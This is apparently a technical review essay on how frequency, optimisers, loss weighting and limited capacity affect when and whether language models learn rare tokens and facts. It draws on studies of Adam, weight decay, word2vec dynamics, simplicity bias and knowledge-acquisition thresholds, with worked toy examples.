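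Kar studied tokens that appeared on average less than once every 20 batches in a small language model's synthetic training data. When Adam had a memory of 20 steps, the model gave these tokens about 7% of their correct probability, as a geometric average. With a memory of 1,000 steps, it gave them 94%. Pretraining batches often contain millions of tokens, so only extremely rare tokens should be underestimated this way in pretraining. Fine-tuning commonly uses small batches, which put many more tokens at risk.

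Muon, a newer optimiser than Adam, adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that models trained with Muon learn rare classes more evenly than models trained with Adam.

Most of these studies sort tokens by how often they occur overall. A rare fact can consist entirely of common tokens, and the studies do not measure how quickly each optimiser learns such facts.

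### Weight decay

Developers usually combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. This shrinking continues whether or not a token appears, but the gradient updates that counteract it depend on the token's frequency, so parameters specific to rare tokens should shrink more. Weight decay also means that training minimises the loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so matching the empirical distribution no longer gives the lowest total.

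Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, tested the effect of weight decay by training models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. They compared the ordinary average loss with a balanced loss, which gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight however often it occurs. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the ordinary loss from 0.051 to 0.068 and the balanced loss from 0.066 to 0.163. A developer who watched only the ordinary loss could therefore miss most of the damage to rare tokens. Their analysis of a simplified model predicts that tokens below a threshold frequency are not learned at all, and that the threshold rises with weight decay.

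At 0.1, a common default, the balanced loss rose only slightly, from 0.066 to 0.070. The main dataset had just 25,000 reviews, and the smaller models trained on it about 25 times, until they predicted nearly 99% of tokens correctly. Pretraining on trillions of tokens is very different because a model sees most text only once or a few times.

The question still matters because stronger weight decay may improve pretraining on average. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found the lowest loss on held-out text at values of 0.5 to 1.0, for models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. But average loss can fall while loss on rare words rises. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) shows this for a different design choice, vocabulary size. Enlarging the vocabulary of an 85-million-parameter model lowered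 its loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss fell because frequent words dominate it.

### Competition between continuations

Each column of pulls in the table adds up to zero. This is always true because the predicted and observed probabilities both sum to one, so training cannot make one continuation of a context more likely without making others less likely. If token j never follows context c, its pull is −π(c) × q(j given c), which is negative, so the model learns not to predict j there. For example, Port Vila gets a pull of −0.225 after "The capital of France is", although no sentence in the corpus denies that Port Vila is the capital of France.

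Linguists have a similar theory about children, who learn that "she donated the library the books" sounds wrong although few people tell them so. According to the theory of statistical preemption, they learn it by repeatedly hearing a competing form with the same meaning, "she donated the books to the library". The rival theory, entrenchment, holds that hearing "donate" often in any construction is enough to make it sound wrong in constructions they haven't heard it in.

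In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared the two theories in 14 base models, using 120 pairings of English verbs with constructions. They measured how much higher the average surprisal per word was in the unusual form than in the usual one. In LLaMA-2 7B, the difference was 2.41 bits for verbs that strongly prefer one form, such as "donate", and 0.33 bits for verbs that allow both, such as "give". Across 80 verbs, the differences correlated at 0.79 with human judgements.

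To separate the theories, the study matched 20 verbs that have a single dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that lack one. If only overall frequency mattered, the two groups should have had similar results. The average difference was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 bits for the second. Overall verb frequency had some effect, but a much weaker one than the competing form.

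They also changed the frequencies directly by fine-tuning the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on new sentences containing ten of the verbs. Tripling the usual form increased the surprisal difference by 0.73 bits. Making the two forms equally frequent reduced it by 0.43 bits, and tripling the unusual form reduced it by 0.29 bits. Verbs that received balanced data barely changed.

The directions of the effects match what the gradient formula predicts, but their unequal sizes are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues take the larger effect of the usual form as evidence for preemption, but acknowledge that the pretraining text already favoured that form, which may have made it easier to strengthen. Fine-tuning a trained model also shows only that its preferences respond to competition, not how it first acquired them.

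### Changing the weights in the loss

If the training signal for rare items is too weak, one remedy is to give them more weight. *Power-Law Decay Loss for Large Language Model Finetuning* (2025) does this most directly, dividing each token's loss by its frequency raised to a power α. The distribution that minimizes the loss then no longer matches the corpus, because each continuation's probability is proportional to its observed probability times its weight. In the toy corpus with α = 1, Port Vila gets 0.90/0.09 = 10 and Nouméa gets 0.10/0.01 = 10, so the best model gives each of them 50%, even though ninety sentences correctly say Port Vila and only ten falsely say Nouméa. With α = 0.5, the split is 75% to 25%.

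Focal loss, which comes from research on detecting objects in images, uses the model's own predictions instead of frequencies. If q is the probability the model gives to the token that occurred, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ × log q

Tokens that the model already predicts well count for less, and γ sets how much less. This also distorts the proportions. With γ = 1, the best model would give Port Vila a probability of about 77% instead of 90%.

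Su and colleagues point out a further problem. After "I like playing", the word "basketball" has a low probability because "football" and "golf" are also good continuations, so focal loss treats it as hard to learn when it is merely one of several options. Their alternative, MiLe loss, sets the weight from the entropy H of the model's whole prediction:

−(1 + H)^γ × log q

MiLe loss gives all continuations of a context the same weight. If training treats that weight as a constant, MiLe loss changes how much each context counts but not the best distribution over its continuations. Neither loss would favour Vanuatu at the start of training, when the model's predictions are uniform. The model is then equally unsure about both countries, so the pull towards Paris would still be ten times as strong. Both losses shift weight towards Vanuatu only once the model has learned more about France.

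Su and colleagues trained models with 468 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. With γ = 1, MiLe loss improved predictions of medium-frequency and rare tokens. The largest model's average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.7% on common-sense questions with five worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 20.6% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA without examples. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy in nats, rose from 5.47 to 5.49 because frequent tokens dominate the average. At γ = 5, it reached 6.32. The method may also give too much weight to noisy text, since models tend to be uncertain about it.

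In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) focus on the frequency of facts instead of tokens. They argue that when a corpus contains some facts far more often than others of the same type, a model may ignore the subject of the question and give the most common answer. The blind model does this when it names Paris as the capital of Vanuatu. The likelihood objective penalises this shortcut, so a model can keep using it only because its training or capacity is limited.

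Despite its name, PretrainRL starts from base models that have already finished pretraining. For each type of question, the researchers collect the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probability. They train on pairs of right and wrong answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also add the ordinary next-token loss on the correct facts, because DPO can widen the gap between the two answers by lowering the probability of the wrong one without raising that of the right one.

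On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. DPO alone lowered it to 9.7%, while the next-token loss alone raised it to 30.0%. Ordinary likelihood training on the same facts can therefore produce about two-thirds of the gain. The researchers also trained on PopQA itself, repeating its roughly 13,000 items three times, so the result appears to measure how well the model stored facts it was given and to provide little evidence about rare facts outside the training set.

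The extra training lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6% to 81.0% on the school maths problems of GSM8K, but raised it from 14.5% to 17.2% on the harder MATH benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe this as no noticeable overall decline, but a loss of nearly six points on BBH is substantial for a method meant to leave other abilities intact.

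## The order in which associations are learned

The order in which a model learns associations depends partly on frequency, because frequent contexts produce larger updates. It also depends on how many words share a pattern, and may depend on how many tokens the model has to combine to detect it. The best-understood case is word2vec, a 2013 method whose learning order researchers have largely worked out mathematically.

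### word2vec and PMI

word2vec gives every word a vector, which is a list of numbers, and scores a pair of words by the inner product of their vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries). Training raises the scores of pairs that occur near each other in the corpus and lowers the scores of random pairs. In its simplest form, the loss for words i and j with score x is

P(i, j) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + P(i) × P(j) × log(1 + e^x)

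Setting the derivative to zero gives e^x = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)). The best score for a pair is therefore its PMI, in nats, as Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014. In the toy corpus, Paris and Lyon have the same PMI with France, so a perfect word2vec model, unlike a language model, would not learn which of them is the usual answer.

Real word2vec models have too few parameters to reach this optimum. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, used vectors of 200 numbers for 10,000 words, which is 2 million parameters for about 50 million pairs. To find out which approximation training reaches, they replaced the loss with a polynomial that is close to it when scores are small. The target for each pair then becomes

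M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] / (½ × [P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j)])

These values form the normalised co-occurrence matrix. For France and Paris, M and the PMI in nats are both 0.105, but M always stays between −2 and 2. For Vanuatu and Port Vila, M is 1.64 and the PMI is 2.30. Vanuatu and Paris never occur together, so M is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity.

Keeping the values bounded greatly improves accuracy on a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". The best 200-number approximation of M scored 66.3%, close to word2vec's 68.0%. The same kind of approximation of the PMI table scored 8.4%, because it used most of its capacity on pairs that rarely occur together.

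### Strongest patterns first

A symmetric table such as M is a sum of simple patterns:

M(i, j) = Σ_k λ_k × v_k(i) × v_k(j)

Pattern k gives each word i a value v_k(i), and λ_k is the pattern's strength. (In mathematical terms, the patterns are eigenvectors and the strengths are eigenvalues.) Suppose training starts from very small random vectors, and let y be how much of pattern k the model has learned. Karkada and colleagues found that, in suitable units of time,

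dy/dt = y × (λ_k − y)

Growth is slow at first because y is small, then speeds up, and stops when y reaches the pattern's strength, λ_k. Starting from y₀, y reaches half of λ_k after a time of about (1/λ_k) × ln(λ_k / y₀). If y₀ is 0.0001, patterns with strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 are half learned at times 1.2, 9.2 and 69. The model therefore learns the patterns almost one at a time, strongest first, until it has used all its dimensions. Stopping early has the same effect as using vectors with fewer dimensions. The proof for random starting vectors has a gap, but training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia followed the predicted curves closely.

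A pattern's strength depends partly on how many words share it. If every pair among 100 words has an M value of 0.1, a slight excess over chance, the group forms a pattern with a strength of about 10. Two words that occur only with each other form a pattern with a strength of at most 4. Models therefore tend to learn broad topics before isolated pairs, even pairs with a very high PMI. On Wikipedia, the three strongest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. Adding weaker patterns can make a relation harder to pick out, as it did for "went" and "going", whose relation depends mostly on a handful of strong patterns.

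A model can also associate words that never occur together if they share patterns of co-occurrence with other words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studied the names of the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. The vectors still formed a circle in word2vec-type models after the researchers removed every sentence that named two months, because other seasonal words still provided information about the order. The researchers could rebuild the circle from each month's co-occurrences with 100 seasonal words, but not from its co-occurrences with number words such as "seven".

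The model learns patterns cleanly one at a time only if the loss gives every pair of words equal weight, which means reducing the weight of frequent pairs. word2vec approximates this by randomly discarding many occurrences of common words, and its patterns mix slightly during training. Other weightings can change the order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that reweighting a squared-error loss made a simplified model of next-token prediction learn all the patterns at the same time.

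### The distributional simplicity bias

word2vec learns only from pairs of words, but language models can also use combinations of three or more tokens. The number of tokens that a statistic involves is its order. The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn low-order statistics of their data before high-order ones.

In the toy corpus, a first-order (unigram) model captures only how common each token is. A second-order (bigram) model predicts from the previous token, so after "is" it behaves like the blind model from earlier. A third-order model predicts from the previous two tokens, such as "France is" or "Vanuatu is", which is enough to copy the corpus exactly. The bias implies that a language model should pass through these stages in order, so it should answer "Paris" for Vanuatu before it learns the correct answer.

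The first evidence came from image classifiers. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and on three artificial versions of it. The crudest version kept only the average image of each class and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and its images looked like coloured noise. For about the first 50 training steps, a network trained on this noise classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on the two more realistic versions matched that accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

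Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended the idea to text and proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent of averages and correlations in images. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of one entry is the frequency of the corresponding token at that position, and the average product of two entries is the frequency with which the two corresponding tokens appear together.

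They then generated nonsense text from unigram and bigram models of the Pile and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. The loss on unigram text reached its low point first and the loss on bigram text second, both between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the nonsense lacked. In the larger models the losses later fell again, probably because these models had learned to identify the kind of text from the start of a sample. Losses on 3-gram and 4-gram text did not rise in this way, so the evidence for separate stages is weaker at higher orders.

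To test higher orders directly, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made imitations of a collection of children's stories that kept only interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They used these imitations to test models trained on the real stories. For a model that fills in missing words, the loss on the order-3 imitation barely changed after 30,000 steps, while the loss on the order-33 imitation was still falling at 100,000. A small next-token model stopped improving on the low-order imitations within 500 steps but kept improving on the higher-order ones. The sampling method may have left some unintended correlations in the imitations.

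Later work supports the main finding. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. One found that early in training, language models form a small internal network for bigram prediction. The other found that the models' predictions resemble unigram statistics first, then bigram, then trigram, across model sizes and designs. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in models that generate images by removing noise, so the bias is not limited to classifiers or text.

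### Learning curves of individual tokens

Chang and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models that went through these stages. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, they mostly wrote coherent sentences. Their surprisals were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and later to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

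Chang and colleagues then tested which properties of the text predict when and how well a model learns a token. Models reached lower surprisal on frequent tokens, acquired them earlier and forgot them less. For each measure, the table shows the share of variation explained by the token's log frequency and the additional share explained by its 5-gram probability (its probability given the previous four tokens).

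| Measure | Explained by token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability |
|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9% |

A token's frequency is mostly a predictor of when a model learns it. How well the model eventually predicts the token, and whether it forgets it, depend more on the token's probability in context. One would expect this if frequency mainly affects how fast the model learns, while conditional proportions determine the probabilities it learns toward.

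The unigram stage helps explain why a token's frequency strongly affects when it is learned. A model that knows only overall frequencies assigns 6.6 bits of surprisal to a token that makes up 1% of the text and 16.6 bits to one that makes up 0.001%. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 15.6 bits for either. The unigram stage therefore improves predictions of common tokens but worsens predictions of any token rarer than one in 50,000. A model can learn these rare tokens only once it starts to use context.

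Context frequency had a smaller effect, explaining less than 3% of the variation in any measure. Learning was slightly earlier and more stable in frequent contexts. This is only an indirect test of how a context's share of the corpus affects learning, because the researchers averaged the frequencies of the context's individual tokens instead of counting the exact context. Final surprisal was also higher in frequent contexts, perhaps because descriptions of common situations allow more continuations.

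Much of the learning order was the same in all five training runs, even though the data order differed. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves. Even sudden rises and falls often recurred at the same stage, so the batch of text at that moment cannot have caused them. Chang and colleagues suggest that some kinds of learning become possible only after others. They also note that a model can improve its overall distribution while giving less probability to the token that happened to occur, so "forgetting" does not always make the model worse.

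The models were trained on more than six passes through 5.1 billion tokens of text. Larger models can learn some tokens that small ones never learn, and they usually do so late in training.

### Simplicity or frequency

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility, but do not test it, that the simplicity bias is really a frequency bias. Networks might favour whatever patterns are over-represented in their data, and simple patterns might happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect.

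The two explanations are hard to separate because longer patterns contain shorter ones. Every occurrence of "France is" is also an occurrence of "is", so a short context can never be rarer than a longer one that contains it. In the toy corpus, "is" occurs 1,000 times, "France is" 900 times and "Vanuatu is" 100 times. A model that learns simple patterns first and a model that learns frequent patterns first would both start with what follows "is".

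Order in this sense cannot be the whole explanation, because word2vec learns some patterns long before others even though all the statistics it uses are pairwise. Reweighting can change the sequence in related models, and repeating examples can have a similar effect. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes identifying the examples that a language model is slow to learn, then repeating or rephrasing them so that it learns easy and difficult features at more similar speeds. If this works, showing the model difficult examples more often can make up for their difficulty, but that doesn't show that they were difficult only because they were rare.

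We should also expect simple patterns to come first even when all patterns are equally frequent. Rende and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network in which the last layer can learn pairwise patterns alone, while patterns among three tokens need both layers. If all the weights start at zero, the last layer starts learning immediately, but the first layer does not change, because its updates are proportional to its own weights and to those of the last layer. With small random weights, the first layer would start slowly, and more frequent patterns would shorten this delay but not remove it.

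Their experiment with artificial data fits this account. They generated sequences from a formula in which tokens interact in groups of four. A three-layer model learned the best pairwise approximation first, then the best approximation with groups of three, and finally the full pattern. The order therefore does not depend on features peculiar to natural text. However, the experiment does not rule out the frequency explanation, because the pairwise approximation already accounted for part of the data.

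### An experiment to separate them

A cleaner test would give a model simple and complex patterns whose frequencies the researcher controls. One could add sentences of invented words to a training corpus, each ending in either "dax" or "wug", according to one of two rules:

| Words before the ending | Simple rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| blick tove | dax | dax |
| blick mave | dax | wug |
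| snorp tove | wug | wug |
| snorp mave | wug | dax |

Under the simple rule, the first word decides the ending. Under the combined rule, each word on its own is followed by "dax" half the time, so only the pair of words predicts the ending. If all four word pairs are equally common, learning either rule reduces the surprisal of the ending from 1 bit to 0, so both rules lower the loss per sentence by the same amount even though they depend on different numbers of words. In practice, each rule would need its own invented words to keep the two from interfering.

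The rules are still imbalanced, because "blick" comes before "dax" in two of the four cases under the simple rule, so the informative pair occurs twice as often as any informative group of three under the combined rule. Doubling the number of combined-rule sentences would correct this. The model should then learn both rules at about the same time if only frequency matters, but learn the simple rule first if simplicity matters as well. In the second case, the researcher could keep adding combined-rule sentences until the model learned both rules at about the same time. The number added would measure how much extra frequency offsets one additional token of complexity. That number might depend on the optimiser, since Adam reduces the effect of frequency on the size of updates.

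*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, argues that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence of how data shape a model, but researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost. Invented sentences like these would take up a tiny share of a large corpus, so a developer could add them to a training run already planned and use its checkpoints to see when the model learns each association.

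## How limited capacity decides between common and rare patterns

Rare contexts produce small updates, so a model may not learn them in the time available. Frequency also matters because capacity is limited, and this would be true even if training never stopped. If very few sentences in the toy corpus are about Vanuatu, learning to use the country in its predictions reduces the model's average loss only slightly, and a model short of capacity might lower its loss more by storing something else.

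### Loss saved per stored bit

A model that cannot store every pattern in its corpus reaches its lowest possible loss by storing the patterns that save the most loss for the capacity they take up. A pattern's total saving is its share of all predictions times the surprisal it saves each time it applies. Dividing this by the storage it needs gives its value per stored bit. Here are four invented patterns:

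| Pattern | Share of predictions | Bits saved each time | Bits of storage | Fall in average loss | Fall per stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rule | 5% | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Home town of a famous person | 0.1% | 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Slight preference between two spellings | 1% | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Home town of an obscure person | 0.001% | 8 | 8 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

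With 28 bits of capacity, the best model stores the grammar rule and the famous person's home town. With 33 bits it adds the spelling preference, and it needs 41 to add the obscure person's home town. The spelling preference applies ten times as often as the famous person's home town, but it saves so little each time that the best model includes it only at the higher capacity.

Among isolated facts, frequency alone determines which are most worth storing. Each home town in the table is one of 256 equally likely towns, so it takes 8 bits to store and saves 8 bits of surprisal whenever it comes up. The value per stored bit is therefore the fact's share of predictions. A rule can be worth more than a fact because the same stored bits help in every context the rule covers. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) similarly separates transferable rules from isolated facts to analyse false statements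 by language models.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, write the allocation as an optimisation problem. Let p(i) be the frequency of pattern i, as a share of the data, m(i) the number of bits a model stores about it, and D(m(i)) the avoidable surprisal that remains. The best model with capacity C minimises

Σ_i p(i) × D(m(i)), subject to Σ_i m(i) ≤ C

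A model can therefore store part of a pattern. In one case that Pan and colleagues solve, each additional bit stored for a pattern reduces its remaining surprisal by a constant factor. If that factor is two, a pattern four times as common as another gets two more bits, and patterns below a cutoff frequency get none. In their experiments with invented biographies of unequal frequency, the smallest models lowered their loss only on the most common biographies, and larger models also lowered it on progressively rarer ones, as predicted.

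### A threshold frequency for facts

When many facts are equally common, a small change in their frequency can determine whether a model learns nearly all of them or none. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of ordinary web text and biographies of fictional people. Each biography gave a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and its wording varied each time it appeared. To test a fact, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether the model completed it with exactly the right answer.

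A 410-million-parameter model trained on a mixture with 1.28 million biographies recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 30% of the data. When they made up 40%, it recalled 80% of the facts. A 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies changed less abruptly:

| Biographies' share of the data | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
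| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing scores 0.4%. The reported scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds, which differed by only a few points. When the model's size was increased at a fixed share, recall similarly stayed near zero up to some size and then climbed quickly past 60%. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jumps are not caused by requiring an exact answer.

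The small model had enough capacity for these facts. Each biography contains about 46 bits of random information, so the whole set contains about 15 million bits. The same model recalled 87% of the facts when biographies made up 80% of the data. When their share was lower, it evidently used that capacity for web text.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Every bit of an isolated fact saves the same amount of loss, but web text has diminishing returns, because a model that already stores its most useful patterns gains less from storing more. They assume that the best achievable loss on web text falls with capacity M as

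C + A × M^(−α)

where C, A and α are constants. One further bit of capacity then saves A × α × M^(−α−1) on web text. A bit of a fact saves the fact's share of the corpus, so a model should store the fact only if that share is larger. When facts are a small part of the corpus, the threshold frequency is therefore proportional to

M^(−(α+1))

An example shows why the change can be sudden. Suppose that 1,000 equally common facts of 10 bits each make up 30% of a corpus. Storing one bit of a fact then lowers the average loss by 0.3/1,000, or 0.0003 bits. Suppose also that a model with a capacity of 50,000 bits uses all of it for web text, and that the last of those bits also lowers the loss by 0.0003 bits. Any smaller model should store no facts, but a model with 60,000 bits should store all of them, because each of its extra 10,000 bits lowers the loss more when used for facts than for web text.

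Raising the facts' share to 40% does the same for the 50,000-bit model. Each bit used to store a fact now saves 0.0004, and if α is 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues measured, only about 35,000 bits of web text save at least that much. The remaining 15,000 or so bits are more than enough for all the facts, although the best model of this size stored none of them when their share was 30%.

To test the formula, the researchers included 10,000 biographies in the corpus at unequal frequencies, together making up 1% of it. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer, compared with about 19 times under the prediction.

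### More exposures and fewer facts

In this theory, the threshold is a share of the corpus rather than a number of exposures, so training longer on the same mixture should not help a model learn a fact that falls below it. Gu and colleagues tested this by keeping the biographies at 20% of the data and training the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before. The model's recall stayed near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The 410-million-parameter model also recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures.

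They also measured how much training the small model needed to recall 40% of the facts. When biographies made up a large share of the training data, halving that share roughly doubled the training needed. At lower shares, the training needed rose much faster, and at 25% it was more than 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher shares predicted.

If the share of each fact matters, discarding some facts should help the others. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20% of the corpus but removed some of them at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often. For the 410-million-parameter model, the results were:

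| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

These scores appear to count the discarded biographies as failures. If so, the model that saw a quarter of the biographies learned nearly all of that quarter, and the best result came from discarding just enough to pass the threshold. The location of the jump also fits the earlier experiment, in which the full set produced a jump when it made up between 30% and 40% of the corpus. With 62.5% of the biographies kept, each one appears as often as it would if the full set made up 32% of the corpus. With 56.25% kept, the equivalent figure is 36%.

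A second remedy is to state facts more briefly, so that each can appear more often in the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues tried this with real Wikipedia biographies, adding short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation while keeping biographical text at 10% of the training data. Short entries equal to 30% of the original biographies' length roughly tripled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned about 20 times as many facts. One would expect such a disproportionate gain if many facts had been just below the threshold.

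Thresholds also appear when models learn simple procedures. In another experiment, the mixture contained examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, and models again gained the ability suddenly as either model size or the examples' share of the mixture increased. One model answered 60% of randomly chosen test questions correctly after seeing less than 5% of all possible questions, so it had learned more than individual answers.

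These results make small models an unreliable guide to which data will help a large one. A developer who tests a specialised dataset on a small model may see no benefit because the facts in it are too rare for that model to learn, even if a larger model would learn most of them.

### Utility and the strength of features

Gu and colleagues' theory describes the best model of a given size, but not how training reaches it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied both the best allocation of capacity and the training process. They began with a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once. For each task, the network calculates several numbers from a random input, and each number depends on one feature, meaning one direction in the input. The tasks share a layer of N units that can carry at most N features to the output.

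If the layer leaves out feature j of task k, the average loss rises by

u(k, j) = π(k) × λ(k, j)

where π(k) is the task's frequency as a share of the data, and λ(k, j) is the feature's strength, the amount it reduces the loss each time the task appears. Huang and colleagues call the product the feature's utility. In their setup no two tasks share a feature and every feature takes up one unit, so the network reaches its lowest loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. This is the earlier rule about loss saved per stored bit, with units in place of bits.

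For example, suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another makes up 15%, and each has three features with strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task's features and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare task's. A network with two units should use both for the common task, although the second feature is only a quarter as strong as the rare task's best one. If it had a third unit, it should use that one for the rare task.

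The trained networks closely matched these predictions, and training ten times longer did not improve their loss. In some runs, the researchers also varied how many features each task needed. A task needs more features when their strengths decline slowly, because no small set then accounts for most of the task. In these runs, utility still predicted the order in which wider networks picked up features, but frequency alone no longer did. Networks can therefore pick up the one strong feature of a rarer task before the many weak features of a common one.

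### The update-and-forget cycle

Between appearances of a rare task, updates from other tasks can also undo what the model has learned about it. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit and two tasks that need different features. The unit's angle, θ, can vary from 0 degrees, where the unit serves only the common task, to 90 degrees, where it serves only the rare one. An example of the common task changes θ by about −η × sin 2θ, and an example of the rare task changes it by +η × sin 2θ, where η is the step size.

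When θ is small, sin 2θ is close to 2θ. With a step size of 0.01, one rare example therefore increases the angle by about 2%, while 100 common examples reduce it by about 87%. The unit loses most of what it learned about the rare task before the next rare example arrives. With two units, each can learn a different task.

In a larger network, the common tasks stop interfering once the network has learned them well. Huang and colleagues prove that the size of their combined gradient is at most

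2 × √(λ₁ × δ)

where δ is the loss on the common tasks that the network could still remove by learning more features, and λ₁ is the highest utility of any of their features. A wide layer can bring δ close to zero, so the common tasks hardly change it any more. In a narrow layer δ stays large, and the common tasks keep pulling on units that the rare task might use.

To test whether forgetting matters separately from frequency, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missing examples into one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but forgot nearly all of it before the next one, whereas wide networks remembered enough to build on.

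### Injected tasks in OLMo models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in language models. They pretrained models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They picked 100 tokens at random, assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99, and inserted short sequences of two of these tokens and an answer into the training text. In a comparison task, the answer indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In an addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. They varied the injection rate from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

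The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They also answered correctly on pairs that were not in the training text, so they had learned the hidden numbers as well as memorising examples. For the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal values that represented the order of the tokens. Changing a token's position along this direction changed the model's answer in the expected way 96% of the time. The direction emerged faster in larger models and when the task was more frequent.

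The spacing of examples mattered here too. When the researchers inserted N examples every N batches, models finished with a higher loss on the task if N was large, even though they saw the same total number of examples. When N was small, the spacing made almost no difference.

To measure interference directly, Huang and colleagues studied the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task. They calculated the gradient of the task's loss over all 10,000 pairs and compared its direction with that of the gradient from ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was below 0.0001 (±0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 (±0.09) in the 20-million-parameter model.

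The small model's average is hard to interpret as interference, because a positive similarity means that the two gradients point partly the same way, so a step on ordinary text would tend to help the task. The wide variation from batch to batch is better evidence of interference, since it implies that ordinary text kept moving these neurons along the direction the task depended on. In the larger model, ordinary text hardly moved them along that direction. When a batch contained the task, its overall gradient also aligned with the task more consistently in the larger model (0.08, with a spread of 0.02) than in a 300-million-parameter model (0.04, with a spread of 0.04).

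### Comparing the two explanations

The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. Huang and colleagues' utility rule describes the best allocation, and their analysis of training leads to the same threshold. They prove that a rare feature can stay in the layer only if its utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature the layer would otherwise keep. If it does not, later updates replace it, which lowers the average loss. Gradient descent therefore reaches the best allocation by forgetting such features. The near-zero recall after 3,000 exposures fits this account and the knapsack argument equally well, because Gu and colleagues did not check whether their models briefly learned each biography and then lost it.

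The best allocation of a model's capacity depends only on each pattern's share of the corpus, so it should make no difference whether 100 examples arrive together or one at a time. Huang and colleagues found that the spacing did make a difference. A model may therefore fail to learn a pattern that the best model of its size would include, because the examples come too far apart.
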